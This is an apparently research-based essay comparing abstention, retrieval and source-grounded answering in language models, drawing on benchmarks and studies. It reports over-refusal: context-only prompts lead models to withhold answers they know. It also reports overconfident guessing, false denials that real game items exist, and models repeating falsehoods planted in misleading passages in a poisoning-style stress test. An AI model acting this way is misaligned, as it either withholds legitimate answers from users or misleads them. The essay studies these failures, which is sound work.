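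The reply about waste is a good reason to set the threshold carefully, but a poor reason to abandon it. When λ is right and the model's confidence is accurate, the answers it withholds would do more harm than good on average. Waste occurs when the model's confidence is too low, or when developers exaggerate the harm of errors or forget that refusals also do harm. The formula treats a refusal as harmless. If a refusal harms the user by an amount *d*, because they give up or go to a worse source, the threshold falls to (λ − *d*)/(1 + λ). With λ = 3 and *d* = 0.5, that is 62.5% instead of 75%.

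Most current models seem to be overconfident and to answer too often. Kale found that search made models more overconfident, and the four models Kalai tested answered far too often even when told the penalty for an error. If a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 75%, it is in effect using a lower threshold than the one it was given. Raising the stated threshold would correct some of this error.

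### Have the graders changed?

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score replies out of ten. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and a 5 or 6 for a fair one with some false statements.

Two months later, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of 6,000 hard questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so λ = 1 and the threshold is 50%. The company tells models to answer only if confident. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8 points out of a possible 100. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored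 zero and come fourth.

Scores have risen a lot since then. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The versions aren't directly comparable, but the change of questions can't explain the rise, because the company removed questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on the new set.

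The ranking also depends on λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its score implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable would win under ordinary grading, but Carbon wins with λ = 1. With λ = 3, Carbon would lead by about 45 points to 2.

The broader leaderboards have changed less. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an overall index that combines nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and another 5% depends on how rarely a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. For a model that gets half of the questions right and seldom guesses wrongly, a wrong guess now lowers the index about as much as a right one raises it. But HLE-Diamond, another test of hard questions, counts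 for 10% and gives no credit for declining, and pass-or-fail tests of computer tasks count for another 25%. GPT-5.5 took first place on an earlier version of the index, although *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that it was more likely than its competitors to give wrong output confidently.

Another important limitation of AA-Omniscience is that it doesn't let models search. It rewards a model for recognizing what it doesn't remember, which is a different skill from recognizing that a search has failed. Do Rosario and colleagues applied a penalty to systems with retrieval, but their test had only 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents.

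## The case for answering only what the sources support

The third view in this dispute is that a model that has searched should base its reply on the text it found rather than on its own confidence. If the text answers the question, the model gives the answer and cites the text. If the text answers only part of the question, the model gives that part and says what is missing. If the text doesn't answer any of the question, the model searches again or says it doesn't know.

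Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of an employee who asks for the specifications of the server used in Project X. A single search finds project documents that mention only the server's ID. Google's search agent then looks up the ID in a second database and keeps searching until it has enough to answer. If the second database has no entry, the honest partial answer is the ID and a note that the specifications are missing.

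This view has a strict and a looser version. In the strict version, the model ignores its memory, and developers often implement this with a prompt such as "answer only from the documents provided". In the looser version, the model weighs the documents as evidence alongside what it already knows. Joren and colleagues, who did the most to develop the view, hold the looser version. Their ideal model answers when the text and its own knowledge together are enough, and otherwise abstains or asks for more information.

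### Enough to answer, or merely on topic

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate the difference between sufficient context and text that is merely on topic. Their example question asks which famous laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A text saying that the code comes from Room 404, which held the central database of error messages at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient context. Another text, explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find the page, perhaps because of a typing mistake or because someone has moved it, is on topic but doesn't help answer the question.

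Formally, a text *C* is sufficient for a question *Q* if some answer *A′* is plausible given the information in *C*. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born, but not necessarily true.

Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The answer doesn't have to appear in a single sentence. In another of Joren and colleagues' examples, the question is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The text is sufficient because it names the British Railways Board as the publisher and says elsewhere that the Board operated from 1963 to 2001.

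To test whether a program could make these judgements, the researchers had people label 115 pairs of questions and texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the labels 93% of the time. A simpler method, checking whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the text, matched them 81% of the time.

### Selective generation

Joren and colleagues built a system on top of this label that decides whether to show the model's answer or abstain. They call it selective generation, and it works in four steps:

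1. *A rater labels the text.* To save computing, they used a smaller model than Gemini, called FLAMe. It reads the retrieved text in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole text sufficient if any one chunk is. An answer that depends on facts in two different chunks could therefore slip past it.
2. *The model rates its own answer.* An open model writes 20 answers to the question and then judges several times whether its answer is right. This would cost too much with a commercial model, so they asked those models just once, for their two most likely answers and a probability for each.
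3. *A logistic regression combines the two signals.* This is a simple statistical formula that the researchers fit to questions with known answers. It estimates how likely the model is to be wrong.
4. *A threshold decides.* The system abstains if the estimate is too poor. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually raises selective accuracy.

Written in terms of being right instead of wrong, the formula in the third step is

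*P*(right) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *a* + *b* × confidence + *c* × sufficient.

Here "sufficient" is 1 or 0, and the regression finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the data. The table uses invented values (*a* = −2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1.5) to show what the system would do in four cases.

| Model's confidence | Retrieved text | Estimated chance of being right | Threshold of 60% | Threshold of 75% |
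|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Sufficient | 90% | Answers | Answers |
| 0.9 | Insufficient | 67% | Answers | Abstains |
| 0.4 | Sufficient | 67% | Answers | Abstains |
| 0.4 | Insufficient | 31% | Abstains | Abstains |

Strength in either the model's confidence or the source text can make up for weakness in the other. The developer sets the threshold for answering and can change it without retraining the model. Joren and colleagues suggest a strict threshold for medicine and a lenient one for creative work.

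Adding the sufficiency label to the model's confidence, instead of using confidence alone, raised accuracy on the questions answered. The gain was 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Google's open model Gemma. It was largest for Gemma on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, when the system answered only the questions it was surest of. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained more than 5% on HotpotQA when the system answered about 70% of the questions. But Gemma gained nothing on Musique, the harder set, where it got only 18% of the questions right and the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight.

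These gains are useful but not transformative, and the only comparison is with the model's own confidence. The system also gives either a full answer or none, so the experiment doesn't test the part of the view that favors partial answers, like the one that would help the employee asking about Project X.

### Declining whenever the text falls short

Joren and colleagues reject the simpler rule of abstaining whenever the rater labels the text insufficient, because the large models they tested, all from 2024, answered 35–62% of such questions correctly.

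Some of those answers were lucky, since even a guesser has a 50% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right. In other cases, the text contained one missing piece and the rest came from the model's training. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's cast but not their sitcom roles, so those had to come from the model's training. Sometimes the model could already answer the question without the text, but the pattern remained when the researchers removed questions it could answer without retrieval.

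On Musique, the rater judged the text insufficient for 55.4% of the questions, and GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those correctly. Always abstaining on insufficient text would therefore lose 34 right answers per 100 questions and avoid at most 21 wrong ones. That is a bad trade if a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good. If the harm is more than about 1.6 times the good, as it could be in medicine or law, always abstaining on insufficient text would still be better than answering everything. Selective generation is meant to improve on both policies by answering only those of the 55 questions that the model is more likely to get right.

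The figure of 35–62% also depends on the questions. On the 115 that people had labelled, which were designed to be hard to answer without the right text, models were right in only 8–23% of the insufficient cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 10% of these correctly and 40% incorrectly, so it would have done much better to decline them all. There were only about 52 such cases, but the contrast suggests that the crude rule loses many correct answers when models can guess or remember them, and few when they can't.

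Accuracy scores also don't measure whether users can check an answer against its sources, which is a reason to prefer the strict version. When selective generation lets through a confident answer based on insufficient text, no retrieved page supports that answer, so any citation attached to it won't help a user verify it. A user who needs to check the answer, such as a lawyer preparing a court filing, may reasonably prefer a system that withholds some right answers to one that gives them without supporting sources.

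### The cost of a context-only instruction

Developers who want a model to answer only from its sources usually say so in the prompt, and a small experiment shows how many answers this can suppress. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and questions about well-known people and places. The model was told to answer only from the passages supplied and otherwise reply "Not enough information". In one condition, the three passages were true but off topic. In another, the model got no passages and was told to use its own knowledge instead.

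| What the model received | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Passages retrieved for the question | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages, told to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Off-topic passages | 0% | 100% |

When given off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. Even ordinary retrieval did slightly worse than memory, because the search sometimes missed relevant passages. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick had played for, the model replied "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them.

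The experiment used one small model and only 37 different questions, repeated to make 147 runs. But *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) reports similar results for three small models on hundreds of questions. When the passages didn't contain the answer and the prompt told the models to abstain if they lacked information, they answered at most 1% of the time. By contrast, Gemini's product in the CustomGPT.ai test, a larger commercial system, nearly always answered when the document lacked the answer, despite an instruction to decline. A context-only instruction may therefore keep a small model from using almost anything it knows but have very little effect on a large one.

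People who favour the strict version can reply that the model did what the developer asked. A shop's customer-service bot should not fill a gap in the shop's refund policy with what it remembers of other shops' policies. In a case like that, the instruction is meant to produce abstentions like those Fasolino measured.

They can also reply that a model loses less by refusing to answer from memory when it knows less. Fasolino chose famous subjects, on which answers from memory were right 84% of the time. At that rate, answering from memory beats declining unless a wrong answer does more than about five times as much harm as a right one does good. Setiawan's models could answer only 12% of the questions from memory, so they lost very little by refusing to use it. Questions about rare facts, where search matters most, are closer to Setiawan's case.

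For a general-purpose assistant, neither reply justifies a flat "Not enough information" about Kaepernick. A better instruction would let the model answer from memory but require it to say so, as in "The pages I found don't mention this, but as far as I remember he played for the San Francisco 49ers." That would keep the citations accurate without withholding information from the user. Neither experiment tested such an instruction.

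### When the passage is wrong

The second objection is more serious, because it concerns false answers instead of missing ones. Setiawan gave the same questions to the three models with different sets of passages. For the misleading set, a program replaced the correct answer in one passage with a false one of the same type, then mixed that passage with four others that didn't answer the question. A passage naming Tami Lynn as the singer of "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", for instance, now named Anne Archer. Since no passage supported the true answer, the models were supposed to abstain.

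The prompt that had made the models almost perfectly cautious when evidence was missing now often failed. On average they answered 41.6% of the misleading questions, and Llama answered 74.3% of those that came from real Google searches. Of the answers, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and only 3% were correct.

According to Setiawan, the instruction makes the model check whether the passages contain enough information, and a fluent false passage does contain enough. Microsoft's listing of Kalai's dissertation would pass the same check.

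Setiawan compared five ways of getting the models to abstain. With the plain instruction to abstain, the models gave some right answers from good passages. The last column shows how many of those answers each method would withhold.

| Method | Answers misleading questions | Answers questions with good passages | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to use only the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
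| Also told to abstain if they are not enough | 41.6% | 79.3% | (baseline) |
| Also told to reason about this first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compares the answer with the model's memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Checks whether any passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

Asking the models to reason first made little difference. The two methods in the bottom rows repeat the question without the passages. In the first, the system abstains if the model is confident in its remembered answer and that answer differs from the one based on the passages. This caught most of the planted falsehoods but also discarded half of the right answers. In the second, another model looks for passages that contradict the remembered answer. This kept more right answers, but it can't catch an error that is in both the model's memory and the passage.

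Both checks rely on what the models could answer from memory, which was only a few of the questions. Larger models can answer more from memory, which should make the comparison more useful, but Setiawan tested no model above 8 billion parameters. Larger models may also be better or worse at rejecting a false passage, so the 41.6% figure is weak evidence about current commercial assistants.

The result is weaker than it looks as an argument against answering only what the sources support in particular. The models answered 58.2% of the misleading questions when the prompt didn't mention abstaining, so the instruction helped, but not nearly enough. A system that never abstains would have repeated the falsehoods at least as often. The experiment does refute the idea that a model is safe as long as it stays within its sources.

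A false page is easier to catch when another page contradicts it. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, contradictory text is insufficient, so a rater that applied the definition well would flag the conflict and prompt another search or an abstention. Setiawan deliberately excluded such contradictions by surrounding the false passage with passages irrelevant to the question, and suggests that future work test whether passages agree or run a second, independent search. These checks would fail when several pages copy the same mistake.

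### Developers' written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to the looser version than to the strict one. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI told its models to fill gaps with context or "trusted external sources" first, and to ask the user questions only if uncertainty remained. It also told them to express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", especially when a mistake could cause serious harm. One suggested phrase is "If my sources are correct", which suits an answer based on a page the model can't verify.

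In one example from the rules, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, and neither company has explained. The approved reply, which is close to a partial answer, describes what reports suggest, offers possible reasons and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. A reply breaks the rules if it states a reason as fact or if it says that the reason is hard to know and everything is just speculation.

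The same document doesn't require a source for every fact. It approves of a model recalling the MD5 hash of "hello" from memory, because that hash appears all over the web. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that programmers use as a fingerprint for text. The model is unlikely to have memorized the hash of "gremlin", so it should say that it isn't sure and recommend that the user run a dedicated tool. A strict context-only rule would forbid the model from giving either hash unless it had looked it up.

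OpenAI has since revised the rules. According to its *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The first change is directly relevant to premise denial.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be transparent about what they know and do not know. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style advice, on the grounds that replies should suit each user, but kept firmer standards such as approaching questions objectively. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi found the new text similar to the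 old in philosophy and in practice.

Anthropic's counterpart is a "constitution", a written set of principles for its Claude models. According to thezvi, it stresses character and virtue, while OpenAI's document consists of rules for action, and the October revision, if anything, widened the difference. If so, Anthropic relies more on the model's own judgement about when its evidence is good enough.

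A model may not follow the rules a company writes for it. According to CNA, OpenAI acknowledged in October that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised document and said it was exploring new ways to train them on its principles.

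## Does retrieval make models less willing to say they do not know?

People who favor searching before declining assume that a model can admit when its search found nothing useful. If text that looks relevant leads models to answer even when it isn't useful, then developers who replace refusals with searches also make models less likely to admit that they don't know.

Three studies have measured this, with different results. Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less with retrieval, and one model abstained far less. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found a smaller drop in abstention on questions that have no answer. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, found that models admitted ignorance three times as often after one search, but somewhat less often than that when they could keep searching. The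 studies used different kinds of question, and their models behaved very differently before they saw any documents, which helps explain the different results.

### Fewer refusals of questions that have answers

Joren and colleagues compared how often three models from 2024 abstained with and without retrieved text.

| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
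| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

They call the pattern paradoxical and suggest that having any text at all makes a model more confident. But all of their questions had answers. They excluded the false-premise questions from FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. A model that stops abstaining on an answerable question may have done so because retrieval gave it the answer, as intended.

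Gemini seems to be an example of this. A caption in the paper links its 100% to FreshQA. For that set, the researchers used web pages that FreshQA's creators had picked to support the answers. Other figures in the paper imply that Gemini got about 78% of FreshQA right with those pages. If the 18.6% comes from the same set, Gemini got only about 3% of the questions wrong, and nearly all of the refusals that disappeared became correct answers. The other rows may come from other sets. Claude's 52% refusal rate, for example, can't be for FreshQA, because Claude got about 64% of that set right with retrieval.

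Gemini's 100% rate of declining without retrieval is odd, because a model that declines every question isn't separating those it can answer from those it can't. Joren and colleagues suggest that the time-sensitive questions may explain it, but the prompt may matter more. Their main prompt instructed models to answer "using only the provided search results". If the prompt without retrieval kept that line, Gemini was following the instruction, and the figure is weak evidence of which questions it could have answered. The paper doesn't print the prompt used without retrieval for the three commercial models.

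The paper does print both prompts for Mistral 7B, a small open model, and both end with the same advice to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, so this is the cleanest comparison in the paper.

| Questions | Retrieval | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique | No | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| Musique | Yes | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA | No | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

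On Musique, abstentions fell by 18 points while right answers rose by 22, and wrong answers fell slightly. On HotpotQA, abstentions rose a little. Mistral's self-assessment was poor throughout, but retrieval didn't make it worse.

Models also decline more often when the text they are given is insufficient to answer the question. On 115 hand-labelled questions, five models declined 50–73% of those with insufficient text and only 2–11% of those with sufficient text. But without closed-book results for the same questions, we can't tell whether the text made the models more willing to answer.

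### Questions that nobody can answer

Xie and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by including unanswerable questions, for which abstaining is the right response. These make up half of the nearly 1,200 questions, and the researchers matched the two halves for topic and length. Nine models answered with and without a tool for searching a 2025 copy of Wikipedia, which they could use up to ten times per question.

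With search, accuracy on the answerable questions rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%, and correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these as relative changes of 24.0% and 12.8%.

Much of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose correct abstention collapsed from 60.8% to 27.5%. For the other eight, the average fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, while their gain in accuracy was almost as large as before. Leaving out Hermes3-3B also changes the picture for each kind of question:

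| Kind of question | Example | Correct abstention, nine models | Without Hermes3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup? | 65.0% → 60.4% | 63.1% → 63.5% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 69.6% → 60.7% | 67.8% → 64.1% |
| Missing detail | What is the capital of Georgia? | 27.7% → 22.0% | 27.1% → 23.2% |

For the eight models, search made no real difference on questions about the unknown and lowered scores by about four points on the other two kinds. Models did worst on questions with a missing detail, but they already answered nearly three quarters of these without search. For example, a question about the capital of Georgia could mean the country or the state, and a model that picks one makes its mistake before reading any search results.

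A fall of 2.5 points is small, and the language model that scored the replies agreed with a human on only 84 of the 100 checked. Still, seven of the eight models moved in the same direction. The comparison may understate the effect of reading search results, since models with the tool often didn't use it. On questions they handled correctly, six of the models averaged 0.62 searches per question.

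The rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini correctly abstained fell from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with a limit of 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches. Correct abstention also varied with the source. Across six models, it was 50.2% with recent Wikipedia and 46.5% with live web search, which returns more varied material.

Xie and colleagues then sorted the unanswerable questions by what the searches had returned. The six models abstained on only 16–20% of the questions when every document appeared to support some answer, but on 89–99% when every document indicated that no answer existed. Some of this difference must come from the questions themselves, because a famous unsolved problem is easy to recognize as unsolved. Few of the retrieved documents (13–22%) indicated that no answer existed, since people mostly write about what they know. When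 the researchers planted ten documents per question stating that no answer existed, correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search engine ranked those documents too low.

Telling the six models in the prompt that abstaining was an acceptable response raised their correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, which more than offset the drop of about two points caused by search. It also lowered their accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

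Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain after a run of answerable questions, but not after a run of unanswerable ones.

### New things in Minecraft

Unlike a question about the 2030 World Cup, many questions that a model can't answer contain no sign that the answer is too new or too obscure for it. Thakur and colleagues built a test of such questions from the wiki for Minecraft, a video game whose makers regularly add new items and creatures.

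Models could search the wiki only as it stood on 31 March 2025. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 were about things whose pages appeared later, and 700 had answers in the old pages. Each question begins with a short scene from the game, which tends to make the search return related pages. In one, a player riding a horse asks how many armor points copper horse armor would give. The answer is four, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor.

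The models could use their memory as well as the pages, so the test works only if they hadn't learned about the new items in training. To check this, the researchers asked the 300 questions without retrieval. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%, although its training data ended before any of the new pages existed. It must therefore have guessed its correct answers from older game rules, and guessing could explain the other models' scores too.

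They tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without "thinking", a setting in which the model reasons at length before it replies. That made 40 setups.

| Condition | Admits not knowing | Denies the thing exists | Answers anyway | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 32.4% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 13.8% | 29.8% | 68.5% |
| Up to three searches | 46.4% | 17.5% | 36.1% | 69.3% |

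A single search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 setups. GPT-4.1 mini never said it did not know when answering from memory, but did so 33% of the time when given five passages. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 3.7% to 71.3%. The models also attempted more of the answerable questions (97.3%, up from 90.6%), so they had not simply started declining more questions of every kind.

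Part of the rise may come from the prompts. Without retrieval, the prompt told models to decline with "I do not know the answer." With retrieval, it told them to use "The provided context does not contain the answer." Models may be more willing to say that a text lacks the answer than that they don't know it. The second prompt also told models to decline if "the provided context or your own knowledge" lacked the answer. Taken literally, this tells models to decline whenever the passages lack the answer, even when they could answer from their own knowledge. The higher attempt rate doesn't rule out that models followed the instruction literally, since the search found the right passage for 91% of the answerable questions.

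Prompts can change these numbers a lot. Thakur and colleagues also tried a prompt that allowed answers only from a single retrieved passage. Models then declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined 33–78% of the answerable ones, up from 5–19% under the usual prompt.

### Denying what the model can't check

When asked about copper horse armor, Qwen3 32B replied that it was not "a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points. Thakur and colleagues count denying the premise in this way as a failure, because the pages the model retrieved and its training data were both out of date. ChatGPT also wrongly denied that Maduro had been captured.

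One could call the denial cautious, since the model didn't invent a number of armor points for a real item. If denials count as abstentions, the rates in the three conditions become 49.5%, 70.2% and 63.9%. One search still helps and further searches still hurt, but both effects are smaller.

The scoring rule matters more for comparing models. With one search, Cohere's Command A admitted ignorance on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. Counting denials as admissions of ignorance would raise those rates to 72.0% and 73.9%, even though the Qwen3.5 models would often be telling users that a real item does not exist. That is a good reason to score denials separately, especially when another program acts on the reply. A player who has seen copper horse armor in the game will know that the model is wrong, but a program may not.

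A model is sometimes right to deny a question's premise. Xie and colleagues count a reply as a success if it points out that tigers don't lay eggs. That denial is justified because the model has plenty of evidence about tigers. It has none about what a game company added last month, so it has no grounds to deny a premise about that.

Thinking made unfounded denials more common. Without retrieval, turning thinking on lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points in the 13 models that allowed it to be switched on and off, and just over half of the lost abstentions became denials. With one search, the average effect was close to zero, because thinking raised correct abstention in the Qwen3 models about as much as it lowered it in the others. The prompt did not state that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge. Adding this would be a simple fix, but nobody has tested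 it here.

### Why further searches undo some of the gain

Thakur and colleagues let models judge whether their passages were enough and search up to twice more. The models then correctly declined to answer significantly less often in 30 of the 40 setups, and their accuracy on answerable questions barely improved.

One question was about the types of Sulfur Cube, a creature added to the game after the cut-off. From memory, GPT-OSS 120B invented three types. After one search, it correctly replied that the passages didn't contain the answer. After further searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, treated the two as the same creature, and listed three sizes.

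Repeated searching also gives models more to read, and the extra text alone might explain the whole fall in correct abstention. Across 11 models, correct abstention was 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten from a single search, and 44.9% with repeated searching, which can supply up to fifteen. The models also had to judge whether the text was sufficient before each new search, and the prompt for that step did not include the question of whether to answer at all.

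Better-targeted retrieval also reduced correct abstention. Across 12 models, plain keyword search gave the highest correct abstention (59.4%) and the least accurate answers. The standard method, which combines keywords with a search by meaning, gave 54.7%. Rewriting the queries and re-ranking the results lowered it to 49.8%. Most differences for individual models were not significant, but correct abstention fell in all 12 models at that last step. Removing the opening scene, which had led the search to return familiar but unhelpful pages, raised correct abstention from 50.9% to 57.4%.

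Commercial search agents typically search several times and rank their results carefully, so they probably most resemble the least favourable of these conditions. Even in that condition, models admitted ignorance far more often than they did when answering from memory.

### Text that nearly answers the question

The Sulfur Cube case suggests that text becomes more misleading as it gets closer to an answer. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, tested this with questions about which disease a drug treats. The models chose from five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". Some pages named the right disease, some named only the broader family it belongs to (such as hyperlipidemia when the answer was familial hyperlipidemia), and some discussed the drug but mentioned neither.

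Across three open models with 7–8 billion parameters, a page that mentioned neither the disease nor its family raised abstention by 28.5 points compared with no page, while a page that named only the family raised it by 14.7 points. When the models did choose a disease, they were right 84–95% of the time with pages that named the disease and 45–59% of the time with pages that named only its family.

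Harder questions might have caused the difference, so Rayeed and colleagues also edited the pages for 130 questions whose page named the disease. They made two versions of each page, one that replaced the disease's name with the name of its family and one that deleted every sentence mentioning the disease. Models abstained 17.4 points less often with the first version than with the second. Because only the page changed, this is the best evidence available that near-answers make models less likely to abstain.

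The effect was stronger in a second test, about which species eat, infect or pollinate others. A page that mentioned neither the species nor its family or genus raised abstention by 12.1 points over no page. A slightly relevant page, which named only the family or genus, lowered abstention by 2.3 points compared with no page.

Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the danger. On 120 questions without options, no model named the exact disease when the page gave only the disease family. Instead, 17.5–45% of the answers gave the family. An answer such as "It treats hyperlipidemia" is true, and it is close to the partial answer that people who want models to stay within their sources would recommend.

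An instruction to decline when the page gives only a broad category didn't solve the problem. It raised abstention by 15.2 points on those pages, but also by 14.0 points on pages that gave neither the category nor the answer and by 9.1 points on pages that gave the answer.

Larger models show the same pattern when they write their own answers. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four open models hard research questions with passages already supplied. Some passages were only on topic, some came from the right documents but lacked the answer, and some contained the answer. The table shows how often the models abstained.

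| Model | On-topic text | Part of the evidence | Text with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Partial evidence lowered abstention by 11–15 points in three of the models. Some of the extra answers may have been reasonable, because a passage can support an inference without stating the answer. In most runs the conversation also included a wrong answer that the model had given earlier, so the exact rates may differ in ordinary use. Abstention varied more between models than between kinds of text, and Nemotron answered almost every question whatever text it was given.

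### How sure are models of their wrong answers?

A system could use low confidence to catch bad guesses, as GopherCite did with its threshold, but only if confidence remains a good guide after a search. In Rayeed and colleagues' test, confidence was a poor guide. When a page named only the broad family an answer belonged to, models of 7–14 billion parameters gave their wrong guesses an average probability of 0.77–0.99. For example, when asked what moxifloxacin treats and given a page that said only "pneumonia", all five models tested picked a specific bacterial pneumonia.

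A confidence threshold is useful only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. With pages that named the disease, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73–87% of the time, depending on the model. With pages that named only its family, the range was 59–72%, where chance would be 50%. A threshold strict enough to remove most of the wrong answers would therefore discard many right ones.

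The overconfidence that Kale found in commercial models with search may be only part of the problem. For GPT-5-mini, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 10 points to 27 with search. But the model got 84.6% of these questions right with search, so even if it had claimed to be certain every time, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by only 15.4 points. Either the model gave some right answers with low confidence, or the two figures cover different sets of answers. A confidence threshold would work badly in either case, but correcting underconfidence would mean answering more often.

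Other work supports the idea that search encourages overconfidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) contrasts search with running code. Faulty code often produces an error message, which alerts the model to the problem. A search engine nearly always returns something, and its results look much the same whether or not they answer the question. This is a plausible explanation for the overconfidence, and it fits the Sulfur Cube case.

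However, the effect isn't universal. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of models that forecast events, found that search helped with economics and sports but was often neutral or harmful for politics and for science and technology. It also cites Lacombe and colleagues (2025), who found that search improved calibration on general questions.

### Where the studies agree, and what would settle the rest

The three main studies disagree mostly about what models do without retrieval. On unanswerable questions, models working from memory correctly abstained 55% of the time in the study by Xie and colleagues, but only 17% of the time in the one by Thakur and colleagues. With search, models correctly abstained 48% of the time in the first study and 46–56% in the second. The tests differ too much for this similarity to mean much, but in both, models with search failed to abstain about half the time.

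The most likely reason the starting points differ is that some questions make the gap in knowledge more obvious than others. A model can recognize without documents that nobody has won the 2030 World Cup, so a search can only distract it. A question about copper horse armor doesn't reveal that the item is new, so a page listing four other materials is a useful clue. If so, retrieval should raise abstention when the gap is hidden and the text clearly lacks the answer, and lower it when the question makes the gap obvious or the text contains something that could pass for an answer. Longer reading and repeated searches seem to make such near-answers more likely.

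This account fits the results, but nobody has tested it by giving the same models both kinds of question under the same prompt. A good experiment would use answerable questions, visibly unanswerable ones and questions about recent additions. Each model would write free answers to them with no text, text that lacks the answer, text that gives part of it and text that gives all of it, always with the same permission to decline. The scoring would separate admissions of ignorance, premise denials and true but incomplete replies.

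A second part could test why repeated searching lowers abstention. One copy of a model would search three times and then answer. A second copy would receive the same pages all at once, without searching, and a third would receive an equal amount of text from a single search. If the second copy abstained as rarely as the first, the pages would be the cause, and comparing the second and third copies would show whether the content of the pages or the amount of text lowered abstention. If the second copy abstained much more often than the first, the cause would be searching itself, and developers could have a copy that had not searched decide whether the evidence is good enough.

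The experiment should include the strongest current models, which none of these studies tested. Thakur and colleagues found that larger models gave more accurate answers, but neither larger nor newer models were better at saying they did not know. The strongest current models may therefore still have this problem.

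## How often are cited answers wrong or unsupported by their sources?

Searching is a good substitute for declining only if the answers are mostly right, and much of its appeal is that users can check them. Whether an answer is true and whether its sources support it need to be measured separately, as the example of the titles of Kalai's dissertation showed.

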